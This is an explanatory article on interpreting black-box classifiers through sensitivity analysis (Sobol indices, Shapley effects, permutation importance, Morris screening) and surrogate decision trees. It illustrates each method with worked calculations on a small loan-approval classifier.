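# Surrogate models and sensitivity analysis as explanations of black-box classifiers

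## What does it mean to say that an input influences a classifier?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns cases to classes, such as emails to "spam" or "not spam" and loan applications to "approve" or "refuse". Some classifiers are simple enough for a person to understand, but many of the most accurate ones, including neural networks, are too complex, and companies keep others secret. Researchers call both kinds black boxes. Anyone with access to a black box can give it a case and see which class it assigns, but not the reason for it.

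People whom these models score have reason to want an explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale et al., 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between three large American credit bureaus. The bureaus may have held different facts about the same person or weighed the same facts differently, and a consumer cannot tell which from the scores alone.

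There are two common ways to find out which inputs influence an opaque classifier. One is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs and measuring how much the output changes. The other is to train a readable model, usually a decision tree, to imitate the classifier, and then examine that model, called a surrogate, to see which inputs it uses. The two methods do not always pick out the same inputs, and even when they do, it is not obvious what this proves about the classifier.

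### A loan classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's classifier reads three independent yes/no facts about each applicant, A, B and C, each of which is "yes" half the time. The classifier approves the loan if A is yes or if B and C are both yes, and refuses it otherwise.

That makes eight possible applicants, all equally likely. The four who have A get the loan, and of the four who lack it, only the one with both B and C does. The approval rate is therefore 5/8. Unlike with a real black box, we know the rule this classifier follows, so we can check any claim about what drives its decisions against that rule.

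The loan classifier returns only a label, approve or refuse. Many classifiers can also return a probability for each class, and whether an input seems to matter can depend on which output an analyst examines. *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis* (Cortez and Embrechts, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which an input lowers the probability of the leading class from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.6 as it moves through its range. The label never changes, so an analyst who sees only labels will conclude that the input has no effect.

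An input's measured influence also depends on the query distribution, which is the distribution of inputs used to probe the classifier or to train and score a surrogate. In the loan example, each of the eight applicants is equally likely. If 99 applicants in 100 had A instead, the rule would be the same, but B and C could decide at most one application in a hundred, and any average over applicants would make them look negligible. Sometimes the analyst cannot choose this distribution. Guidotti and colleagues ask whether the analyst can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, but they set the question aside because they found too little written about it.

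### Three questions that sound alike

An input can matter in at least three senses. The classifier's output may depend on it, it may help to predict the true answer, or it may cause the outcome in the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish such senses by asking what would make an input irrelevant in each.

An input influences a classifier if changing that input alone changes the output for at least one case. Otherwise the input is irrelevant to the output, meaning that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every case x, where f is the classifier, x₋ⱼ is the case with its j-th input left out, and g is some function of the remaining inputs. This definition doesn't involve the true answer, such as whether the borrower repaid. Whether an input has any influence depends only on f, but the amount of influence also depends on the query distribution.

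An input's influence on a classifier differs from its value for prediction. An input is irrelevant to prediction if, among models of a given kind, the best model without it does no worse than the best model with it. This definition doesn't refer to any particular classifier. The lender might hold a record of missed payments that would predict default very well, but if its classifier never reads that record, it has no influence on the classifier.

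An input can also affect a classifier's decisions without affecting its accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the "model reliance" of a fixed model on an input as the factor by which the model's expected loss grows when someone scrambles that input across cases. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a value of 1 means no reliance. If repayment were a fair coin toss, unrelated to A, B or C, the loan classifier would be wrong half the time, whether or not A was scrambled. Its model reliance on A would therefore be exactly 1, even though having A is enough to get any applicant a loan.

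Showing that an input causes an outcome requires a different kind of evidence. An input is causally irrelevant if intervening to change its value would leave the distribution of outcomes the same. Guidotti and colleagues repeat the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier's output depended on snow, and snow presumably predicted wolves in the training photographs, but snow is causally irrelevant to whether the animal is a wolf, because adding it to a scene doesn't change the animal's species.

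*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims from published applied papers that treat an attribution score (a number for how much an input contributed to a prediction) as a causal effect. One such claim is that one input is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such claims without strong assumptions about how the data were generated. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) add in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that even a model with perfect predictions does not show which way causation runs.

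If an analyst changes A on a loan application, resubmits it and gets a different decision, we can safely say that the change in A caused the change in the decision. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) rightly distinguishes the causal structure of a model from that of the phenomenon it models. The new decision is evidence about the lender's software, but it does not show that acquiring A would make anyone more likely to repay.

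The right method can depend on the question an analyst wants to answer. In the experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), one way of dividing credit among inputs worked better for changing a model's predictions, while another recovered more of the true features in biological data when the model used few inputs.

### Where the two approaches came from

Surrogate trees came out of research on neural networks in the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik described TREPAN, an algorithm that uses a trained network as an oracle. It sends cases to the network, collects the predicted classes, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests that ends in a class) to reproduce them. Many earlier methods worked only with certain network designs or training procedures, but TREPAN needed only the predicted classes. Craven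 and Shavlik noted that it would therefore work on other opaque models as well.

The tests used four data sets and networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, which is tiny by later standards. The extracted trees had no more than 15 internal nodes and agreed with the network's classification on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The trees were also accurate. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard program grew directly from the data.

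Sensitivity analysis is older and is used mainly in engineering and environmental modelling. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the design of experiments, a family of statistical methods developed in the early twentieth century to learn as much as possible from costly laboratory and field trials. The field took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers made mathematical models of rivers, reactors and economies practical to run. Its practitioners often knew the equations, since they or their colleagues had written them, but they wanted to know which of the many inputs mattered once all the equations ran together. Local methods measure this around a single chosen setting of the inputs. Global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs over their whole ranges, and in 1993 the mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework for dividing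 the variance of the output among them.

Cortez and Embrechts helped bring the idea to black-box classifiers. They started from a method that varied one input at a time, held the others at their averages, and handled only numerical outputs. They extended it to labels and class probabilities, and allowed several inputs to vary together. To test it, they trained neural networks on two artificial functions in which one input had about 70% of the impact, a second had the rest, and a third had none. Varying one input at a time ranked the inputs well only when the output was a number. Varying all three together gave the intended ranking in all but four cases, and in those four the network returned only labels.

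*Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, Cortez and Embrechts's 2013 follow-up, compared five sensitivity analysis methods on ten artificial tasks, using neural networks, random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) and other models. The 2011 procedure steps through a grid of input values and measures how the response changes. It is related to Sobol's variance decomposition but does not apply it. Cortez and Embrechts had little enthusiasm for surrogates. They objected in 2011 that a tree loses information by dividing the classifier's smooth boundary into steps.

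By the 2010s, researchers in two traditions were asking much the same question about the same models. Guidotti and colleagues treat the two approaches as addressing separate problems. They place the surrogate tree under "model explanation" because it provides a readable stand-in for the whole classifier, and sensitivity analysis under "inspection" because it shows how the classifier behaves. Scholbeck and colleagues want to drop that separation because, they argue, interpreting a model is sensitivity analysis.

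Scholbeck and colleagues argue, roughly, that machine learning can be studied with sensitivity analysis, which examines how any system's output responds to its inputs. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions. One takes data and settings and returns a trained model, and another takes that model and some data and returns an explanation. On their account, every interpretation method shows how something later in the chain changes with something earlier. A surrogate's predictions show how the inputs affect the original model's predictions, and each split in a single decision tree shows how the average target changes when one divides the cases on an input. They also complain about credit, saying that machine-learning researchers reinvented tools that rest on a decomposition the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. Sensitivity analysts have long built their own surrogates,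 which they call emulators, but they design them to need little computation rather than to be easy to interpret.

This classification is persuasive, and it explains why it makes sense to compare the two approaches, since both describe how one function responds to its inputs. They may still rank those inputs differently. Scholbeck and colleagues themselves note that machine learning has no definition of ground-truth importance, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared.

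### Matching the answers and getting the reasons right

An explanation's fidelity is different from its faithfulness. *Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation correctly states what the classifier's output depends on. Suppose an application form records the same fact in two boxes, and the classifier uses only the first. A surrogate tree that uses only the second will match the classifier on every submitted form, but it is unfaithful as an explanation because the classifier's output doesn't depend on the second box.

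The two-box tree can match the classifier while depending on different inputs because of the query distribution. Its fidelity would drop if the analyst also submitted doctored forms on which the boxes disagree. A surrogate that matched the classifier on every possible input would be the same function, so it would depend on the same inputs.

Fidelity is also distinct from accuracy, the share of cases in which a model gives the true answer. On Craven and Shavlik's data set of promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the extracted tree agreed with the truth on 87.6% of test cases but with the network it was imitating on only 85.7%. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found the opposite pattern in networks that predict numbers. Several surrogates imitated their network closely but predicted the true values less accurately than a plain linear model fitted to the data.

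Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, classes the comparison of a surrogate's outputs with the black box's as "output faithfulness", which is another term for fidelity. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a "faithful surrogate" is one that reproduces the original exactly over the inputs of interest. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set a stricter requirement that an explanation reflect the model's actual reasoning process. They point out that using fidelity to test this assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever be found, and would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

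Recent evidence against the assumption comes from language models rather than trees. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when one language model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a set of yes/no reading questions, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the shifts. Part of that gap reflects the mix of questions, since two models' answers can correlate well if both models simply tell the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Where both models had answered correctly, the shifts correlated more strongly than the answers. Still, a close match between two models' answers was a poor guide to whether the same sentences influenced those answers.

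Nobody can look up the right explanation of a real black box, so researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary from task to task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for that reason. The loan classifier is easier because we know its rule. If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, the output averages 5/8, and its variance, the usual measure of spread, is 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64, or about 0.23. All of that variance comes from A, B and C, because the rule uses no other inputs. A is enough for approval by itself, while B and C are enough only together. Which of the three inputs matter, and how much of the variance is due to each?

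## How does sensitivity analysis measure influence?

Some of the variance in the loan classifier's output comes from single inputs and some from combinations of inputs, since B affects the decision only when A is no and C is yes. Sobol's method separates these parts. We can calculate them exactly for the loan classifier, and an analyst can estimate them for a real black box by querying it many times.

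### Splitting up the variance

The calculation starts from the average output and adds corrections. The approval rate is 5/8 overall, 1 for applicants with A and 1/4 for those without, so learning whether an applicant has A moves the expected output up or down by 3/8. This correction is the main effect of A, written f_A. The approval rate is 3/4 with B and 1/2 without it, so the main effect of B is only 1/8 either way, and C's is the same.

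Main effects don't reproduce the rule by themselves. Nobody who lacks both A and B gets a loan, but the average and the two main effects predict an approval rate of 5/8 − 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/8 for these applicants. The missing −1/8 is the interaction between A and B, f_AB. Once we add a correction for every pair and one more for all three inputs together, the sum matches the decision for every applicant:

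f = 5/8 + f_A + f_B + f_C + f_AB + f_AC + f_BC + f_ABC

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) defines the term for any group of inputs as the expected output given those inputs, minus the terms for all the smaller groups inside it. These include the empty group, whose term is the overall average output. A classifier with d inputs has 2^d such terms.

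The variances add up because each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. If we average the product of f_A and f_AB over B while holding A fixed, f_A stays the same and f_AB averages to zero, so the product averages to zero. The same argument works for any two different terms, because at least one of them contains an input that the other lacks. All the cross-products therefore average to zero, and the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the terms. The argument works only if the inputs are independent, since otherwise holding A fixed would change the distribution of B.

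In the loan example, f_A is always plus or minus 3/8, so its variance is 9/64. The other six terms are always plus or minus 1/8, each with a variance of 1/64. The seven variances add up to 15/64, the total variance.

The first-order index of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the total variance:

S_A = Var(E[f | A]) / Var(f) = 9/15 = 0.60

For B and C it is 1/15, or 0.067 each. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input. Four terms contain A (f_A, f_AB, f_AC and f_ABC), and their variances add up to 12/64, so A's total index is 12/15 = 0.80. Four terms contain B, each with a variance of 1/64, so B's total index is 4/15 = 0.267, and C's is the same. An equivalent formula doesn't require listing the terms:

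T_A = E[Var(f | B, C)] / Var(f)

This is the share of the variance that remains, on average, for someone who already knows every input except A.

A total index of zero means that the input has no influence on any case the query distribution can produce, but an input with a first-order index of zero can still have influence. Suppose another lender approves applicants who have exactly one of A and B. Half of those with A get a loan, as do half of those without it, so A's first-order index is zero. But changing A reverses every decision, so its total index is 1.

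### Three correct answers

A's total index differs from its first-order index because it also counts A's interactions with B and C. Neither kind of index divides the whole variance among the inputs. In the loan example, the first-order indices add up to 0.73 because they leave out the interactions, and the total indices add up to 1.33 because they count each interaction once for every input involved in it.

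Shapley effects are a compromise between the two. They come from a 1953 rule by Lloyd Shapley for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Art Owen with applying the rule to output variance in 2014. The inputs are the players, and the value of a group of inputs is the output variance that knowing them would explain. An input's Shapley effect is the amount it adds to this value when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join.

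In the loan example, A adds 9/64 to the explained variance if it joins first, 10/64 if it joins after B or C alone, and 12/64 if it joins last. A takes each position in two of the six possible orders, so its average contribution is 10.33/64, or 0.689 of the total variance. B and C get 0.156 each, and the three shares add up to 1. When the inputs are independent, splitting each interaction equally among the inputs in it gives the same shares. Owen proved that each input's share then lies between its first-order index and its total index.

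| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.600 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.733 |
| Shapley effect | 0.689 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 1.000 |
| Total index | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.333 |

All three measures are correct, but they measure different things. A's first-order index of 60% is the share of the variance that learning A alone would remove, on average. Its total index of 80% is the average share that would remain for someone who already knew B and C. Its Shapley effect of 69% depends on the convention that inputs share an interaction equally, which is reasonable, though nothing in the classifier requires it. The three measures happen to rank the inputs in the same order here, but an input that works mostly through interactions can have the lowest first-order index and the highest total index.

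These indices don't show whether an input raises or lowers the model's output. A's indices would be the same if having A led to refusal. Fel and colleagues add a sign to each input's total index, positive if the class score falls when they hide only that input and negative if it rises.

"Shapley value" can also refer to several other quantities, listed by Borgonovo and colleagues, which differ in what they divide. The popular SHAP method divides a single prediction, and its ranking of the inputs for one person can differ from the ranking for everyone. For the applicant who has B and C but not A, the output is 1, which is 3/8 above average. Shapley's rule splits that 3/8 into +0.29 each for B and C and −0.21 for A. B and C matter most for this applicant, although A has much more influence overall.

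### Estimating the indices by sampling

A classifier with many inputs has too many possible cases to list, so analysts sample them. The standard procedure requires only that they can query the classifier on cases they choose.

1. Draw N cases at random from the query distribution and write them as the rows of a table P, with one column per input. Draw another N cases independently and write them in a table Q.
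2. For each input i, copy P and replace column i with column i of Q. Call the new table P_i.
3. Query the classifier on every row of P, Q and the d mixed tables. This takes N(d + 2) queries.
4. Calculate the variance V of the outputs on P, and then estimate the indices from the differences between matching rows:

T_i = average of ½(f(P) − f(P_i))² / V

S_i = 1 − average of ½(f(Q) − f(P_i))² / V

The two formulas use the same mixed table in opposite ways. Matching rows of P and P_i differ only in input i, so any difference in the output must come from that input. Matching rows of Q and P_i share only input i, so if their outputs are similar, that input must explain much of the variance by itself.

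Both formulas hold in the loan example. Two applicants with the same B and C but independently drawn values of A receive different decisions 3/8 of the time. Dividing half of that by the variance, 15/64, gives A a total index of 0.80. Two applicants with the same A but independently drawn values of B and C receive different decisions 3/16 of the time. Dividing half of that by the variance gives 0.40, and subtracting this from 1 gives A a first-order index of 0.60.

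These estimates have sampling error. With N = 1,000, the loan classifier would need 5,000 queries, and the standard error of A's total index would be about 0.03 if we already knew the overall variance. With N = 100, the standard error of B's first-order index would be about 0.11, which is larger than the index. The estimate could easily be negative, and its exact value would not be meaningful.

Analysts usually estimate this error on a real black box with the bootstrap. They pick N row numbers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the indices from the outputs already recorded for those rows. After a thousand or so repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the indices would vary from one sample to another. The bootstrap requires no new queries, but it covers only sampling error, so it won't reveal a poor choice of query distribution.

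Fel and colleagues applied the procedure to image classifiers. They divided a picture into an 11-by-11 grid, treated each of the 121 squares as an input, and varied each input by fading its square towards a fixed colour. With N = 32, this took 3,936 queries per picture. Their query distribution consisted of partly masked copies of one picture, so the result explains a single prediction, even though the mathematics is that of global sensitivity analysis. Comparing the two indices showed that some details in a picture of a lynx mattered only if an eye was also visible.

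Fel and colleagues drew their masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the space of masks more evenly than random draws. The rows of such a sequence aren't independent, so the ordinary bootstrap doesn't apply, but an analyst can instead repeat the whole run with several randomised versions of the sequence. Fel and colleagues checked convergence by comparing each ranking with the ranking after 10,000 queries. On a coarser 7-by-7 grid, the average rank correlation over 500 pictures was 0.8 after 1,000 queries and 0.97 after 7,000. The ranking had therefore settled down, but it could still be wrong, because the comparison was with a longer run of the same method.

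### Permutation importance

Machine-learning practitioners more often use permutation importance, which is simpler. The analyst shuffles the values in one column of a table of cases, runs the classifier again, and measures how much its outputs or errors change.

In the loan example, shuffling A changes 37.5% of decisions. A affects the decision only for the three-quarters of applicants who don't have both B and C, and the shuffle changes A for half of them. Shuffling B changes 12.5% of decisions, because B affects the decision only for the quarter of applicants who have C but not A, and the shuffle changes B for half of them.

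Each of these percentages is exactly twice the input's unnormalised total index (the index before division by the overall variance), which is 12/64, or 18.75%, for A and 4/64, or 6.25%, for B. This is because shuffling a column in a large table has the same effect as replacing it with new independent draws, which is how the sampling procedure turns P into P_i. Permutation importance is the average squared difference between the outputs of those two tables. The unnormalised total index is half that average, because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. With 0/1 outputs, the squared difference is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it doesn't, so its average is the share of decisions that change.

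An analyst can therefore convert permutation results into total indices by halving them and dividing by the output variance, but only if the inputs are independent and the analyst recorded squared changes in the output. Vannucci, Siciliano and Saltelli (2024), in *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests*, note that earlier work had established an exact relationship between the two measures.

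Random forests use the version based on errors. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data, and the software tests it on the cases left out of that sample, before and after shuffling one input. The increase in error is that input's importance. This measures influence only if the classifier's output is close to the truth. If every approved applicant repays and every refused applicant would have defaulted, shuffling A raises the error rate from 0 to 37.5%, the same figure as before. In the coin-toss case, where the model reliance on A was 1, the error rate doesn't rise.

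SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) also measures predictive performance, which it divides among the inputs by Shapley's rule. The value of a group of inputs is the reduction in expected loss when the model's prediction uses those inputs and averages over the rest. Suppose the loss is squared error. If the loan decisions are always right, A's SAGE value is 0.161 and B's is 0.036, which are their Shapley effects multiplied by the variance of 15/64. If repayment is a coin toss, the values are the same size but negative. A constant forecast of 5/8 then has an expected squared error of 0.27, while the classifier's yes-or-no answers have an error of 0.50, so each input makes the predictions worse.

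Even a total index can measure something other than influence if the analyst calculates it for a function other than the classifier. Vannucci and colleagues give each variable a switch that includes it in a random forest's training data or leaves it out, and take the forest's error as the output. The resulting index shows which variables help in building an accurate forest, not which variables a finished forest responds to.

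### Cheaper methods

N(d + 2) queries can be too many if the classifier is slow or each query costs money. The Morris method gives a rough ranking with far fewer queries. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) describes its steps. The analyst divides each input's range into a few levels and starts from a random case. They move one input by a fixed step and divide the change in the output by the step size to get an elementary effect. In the usual design, they leave that input at its new value, move the next one, and continue until every input has moved once, then begin again from another random case.

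This takes r(d + 1) queries for r starting points, and r is often between 5 and 15. For a picture of 784 pixels, ten starting points would take 7,850 queries. The sampling procedure with N = 1,000 would take 786,000.

The method summarises each input by the average and standard deviation (σ) of its elementary effects, and by the average of their absolute values (μ*). It uses absolute values because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the plain average. For the lender who approves applicants with exactly one of A and B, gaining A helps half of applicants and hurts the other half, so the plain average is zero while μ* is 1. A large σ means that the input's effect varies from case to case, either because it interacts with other inputs or because its own effect is nonlinear. The method can't distinguish between the two.

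In the original loan example, μ* is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for both B and C. Each value is four times the unnormalised total index because the inputs are yes/no facts that are each true half the time, so the Morris and total-index rankings agree. With numerical inputs, a small step usually leaves a classifier's label unchanged, so most elementary effects are zero, and a handful of starting points may miss the decision boundary entirely. Smooth models don't have this problem. Methods that average the squared slope of the output fail on labels, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the boundary.

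The one-input scheme that Cortez and Embrechts started from also takes very little computation, because it varies one input at a time over a grid of about six values and holds the rest at a baseline. But the result can depend heavily on that baseline. If the baseline applicant in the loan example has none of the three facts, A receives all the importance. If the baseline applicant has only C, A and B share the importance equally. If the baseline applicant has all three, changing any one fact makes no difference, so the method assigns no importance to any of them.

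Their many-input scheme avoids this by querying every combination of grid values and averaging the outputs for each value of the input of interest. The number of queries rises very fast with the number of inputs. Three inputs with twelve values each take 1,728 queries, but the eleven inputs in their wine-quality data would have taken more than 362 million, even with only six values each. So they varied one input at a time instead, found that sulphates ranked highest, and then varied sulphates together with each of the other inputs in turn. Alcohol and pH ranked higher in these pairs than they had alone. In 2013 Cortez and Embrechts added three more methods and another measure of importance.

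Their 2011 paper gives three ways to reduce a curve of outputs to a number: the range (highest minus lowest), the gradient (the average size of the change between neighbouring values) and the variance. The choice affects how influential an input appears. Suppose the predicted class goes X, X, Y, Y as one input moves through four values, and X, Y, X, Y as another does. The range and variance are the same for both inputs, but the gradient is three times as large for the second. In the loan example, the many-input scheme gives A 60% of the importance by range or gradient, and 82% by variance.

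The 82% is A's first-order index divided by the sum of all three first-order indices, since averaging over the other inputs gives the conditional means used to calculate those indices. Like the indices, the scheme therefore gives no importance to an input that acts only through interactions, even though it varies all the inputs together. One example is A for the lender who approves applicants with exactly one of A and B. An analyst would have to look at the averages for pairs of inputs to detect such an input.

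### Label, probability, log-odds or loss?

Sensitivity analysis needs a numerical output, and a classifier provides several. An analyst can study the label coded as 0 or 1, the probability p of a class, or the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An analyst who knows the true labels can also study the loss.

Cortez and Embrechts's experiments suggest that measured influence can depend heavily on whether the analysis uses probabilities or labels. On one of their artificial tasks, the many-input scheme and the gradient measure recovered the intended split of 70%, 30% and 0% from probabilities, but gave 20%, 60% and 20% from labels. The two results came from separately trained networks, so some of the difference may be due to the networks.

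A constructed example removes that doubt. Suppose a second lender's classifier uses two independent inputs: whether the applicant has a steady job (half do) and whether the applicant's file has a fraud flag (one in twenty does). Without a flag, the predicted probability of repayment is 0.95 with a steady job and 0.55 without one. With a flag, it is 0.001 either way. The lender approves anyone above 0.5. Suppose also that the predicted probabilities match the actual repayment rates, so that, for example, 95% of unflagged applicants with steady jobs repay.

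| Output and measure | Steady job | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Label (total index) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Probability (total index) | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Log-odds (total index) | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Squared error (increase after shuffling) | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Log loss (increase after shuffling) | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The job never changes a decision, so it has no influence on the label. It ranks first for probability because it changes nearly every applicant's probability by 0.40, while the flag affects few people. Log-odds stretch the differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes the flag's drop to 0.001 large enough for the flag to rank first.

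Log loss and squared error rank the two inputs in opposite orders for much the same reason, even when they score the same predictions against the same repayments. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily than squared error does, and shuffling the flag causes a few very confident mistakes.

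Some measures, such as the delta index that Sadeghi and Matwin also review, avoid part of this problem. The delta index compares the whole distribution of the output with its distribution once an input is known, and it stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the outputs. In this example it is 0.475 for the job and 0.095 for the flag, whether the output is the probability or the log-odds. The index still changes when the output is the label, and the job's index falls to zero, because turning probabilities into labels discards the difference between 0.55 and 0.95.

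The European Commission's Joint Research Centre advises analysts to seek conclusions that are relevant to the question put to the model. An applicant who wants to know why the second lender refused a loan needs an analysis of the label, which depends only on the fraud flag. If the lender also used the predicted probability to set interest rates, a borrower asking about the rate would need an analysis of the probability, and the steady job would be the most influential input.

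## How does a surrogate tree show which inputs matter?

A surrogate tree uses an explicit rule to approximate how the classifier combines inputs to produce a decision, whereas sensitivity analysis only gives each input a number.

### Growing a tree from queries

Extraction takes five steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, which can be real past cases or artificial ones.
2. Run the classifier on them and record its outputs.
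3. Grow a decision tree that predicts those outputs from the inputs.
4. Stop while the tree is still small enough to read.
5. Score the tree on new inputs by comparing its outputs with the classifier's.

The simplest surrogate tree needs only a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example that trains a neural network, replaces the true labels in the training data with the network's predictions, and fits a tree that applies at most three tests to any case.

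The inputs a surrogate tree tests depend on which output it imitates, just as the results of sensitivity analysis depend on which output is measured. For the lender with the fraud flag, a tree that imitates the decisions needs only one test, on the flag, while a tree that imitates the probabilities first tests whether the applicant has a steady job.

Most surrogate trees use the CART algorithm, which Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe as a search for the split that reduces impurity the most. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are in a group of cases. The usual version is the Gini impurity:

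G = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Here pₖ is the share of cases in class k. G is zero when every case has the same class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5 when they are equally common.

In the loan example, 5/8 of applicants get a loan, so the impurity starts at 1 − (5/8)² − (3/8)² = 0.469. Splitting on A creates one branch in which everyone gets a loan, with an impurity of 0, and another in which a quarter do, with an impurity of 0.375. The average is 0.188, a reduction of 0.281. Splitting on B or C first would reduce the impurity by only 0.031, so CART chooses A. It then repeats the search inside each branch. Among applicants without A, splitting on B reduces the impurity exactly as much as splitting on C, so the software has to break the tie, perhaps by taking the first column.

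CART is also biased towards inputs with many possible split points. A yes/no column can be split in only one place, but an income column with a thousand different values can be split in 999, and one of those splits may look good by chance. Some of the other algorithms that Mairhöfer and colleagues describe, such as CTree, reduce this bias by using a statistical test to choose the input before looking for the best place to split it.

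### Getting more cases deep in the tree

A tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the remaining cases. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from a random forest trained on only 404 patients to predict diabetes risk from 384 inputs. After four rounds of even splits, each branch would hold about 25 patients. But the forest can label any number of invented patients, which avoids the shortage.

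TREPAN keeps a list of the tests on the path to each branch. When it needs more cases there, it generates them by drawing each input at random from that input's own distribution in the training data, subject to those tests. Craven and Shavlik set it to consider at least 1,000 cases before every split. TREPAN always expands the branch where a split could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. To find it, TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. After the split on A in the loan example, this product is 0 for applicants with A and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for those without, so TREPAN would expand the second branch. A branch becomes a leaf once it is highly likely that nearly all its cases belong to one class.

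TREPAN's splits can also combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three". On a task of recognising DNA that codes for proteins, its tree had 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for a tree that a standard program grew directly from the data. The node count makes TREPAN's tree look a little simpler than it was, because each node contained several conditions, but the tree still had only 36 conditions in total.

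Because TREPAN draws each input separately, it can generate implausible cases. It might query a lender's classifier with a 20-year-old who has 30 years of employment, and the output would help shape the tree. Bastani and colleagues instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. Inputs vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters are centered on different values, so the mixture can reproduce some of the relationships between inputs. To generate cases for a branch, the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the tests on the path, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each input from the part of its range that the tests allow.

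An older method, born-again trees, draws cases from the whole distribution and throws away those that don't reach the branch. If a branch covers one case in a thousand, the method throws away 999 draws for every one it keeps. Bastani and colleagues drew 1,000 usable cases for each branch in the diabetes example, and their trees imitated the forest better than born-again trees at every size they tried.

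*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a paper on how an attacker could copy a model, presents an algorithm that builds a surrogate tree without random draws. It needs a service that can search a region of possible inputs for a counterfactual, meaning a case that the classifier assigns to a different class. The algorithm starts with the whole input space. If the service finds no counterfactual in a region, the region becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the region and continues. An analyst can stop it at any time and still have a working tree. The method suits classifiers that are themselves built from trees, whose boundaries run parallel to the axes, but even then it can need many queries. For example, if the classes form a chessboard pattern, it needs at least one query per square. Many black boxes also don't provide counterfactuals.

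### How close is the imitation?

The usual measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of held-out cases on which the tree and the classifier predict the same class. If we stop the loan tree after its split on A, it approves everyone with A and refuses everyone else. It disagrees with the classifier only about the applicant who has B and C but not A, so its fidelity is 7/8, or 87.5%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a "tree" with no splits, which approves everyone, already scores 62.5%. The problem is worse when one class is rare. If a lender refuses 2% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 98% fidelity but doesn't explain any refusals. Several other measures are more informative.

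| Fidelity of the one-split loan tree | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement, all applicants | 87.5% |
| Agreement, applicants the classifier approves | 80% |
| Agreement, applicants the classifier refuses | 100% |
| F1 score for approvals | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 |
| Explained variance, using approval rates | 0.60 |
| Explained variance, using yes/no decisions | 0.47 |

Agreement per class shows that the tree's only mistakes are rejecting applicants whom the classifier approves. The F1 score, which Bastani and colleagues use when there are two classes, combines the share of the classifier's approvals that the tree also approves with the share of the tree's approvals that match the classifier's. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The tree approves half of applicants and the classifier approves 5/8, so they would agree half the time even if their decisions were unrelated.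 Their actual agreement is 37.5 percentage points higher, out of a possible 50, which gives a kappa of 0.75.

Explained variance, or R², is the share of the variance in the classifier's output that the surrogate accounts for. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² for local surrogates, which imitate a classifier only near one case. The loan tree's R² is 0.60 if each leaf returns its approval rate (1 with A, 1/4 without), but 0.47 if each leaf returns yes or no.

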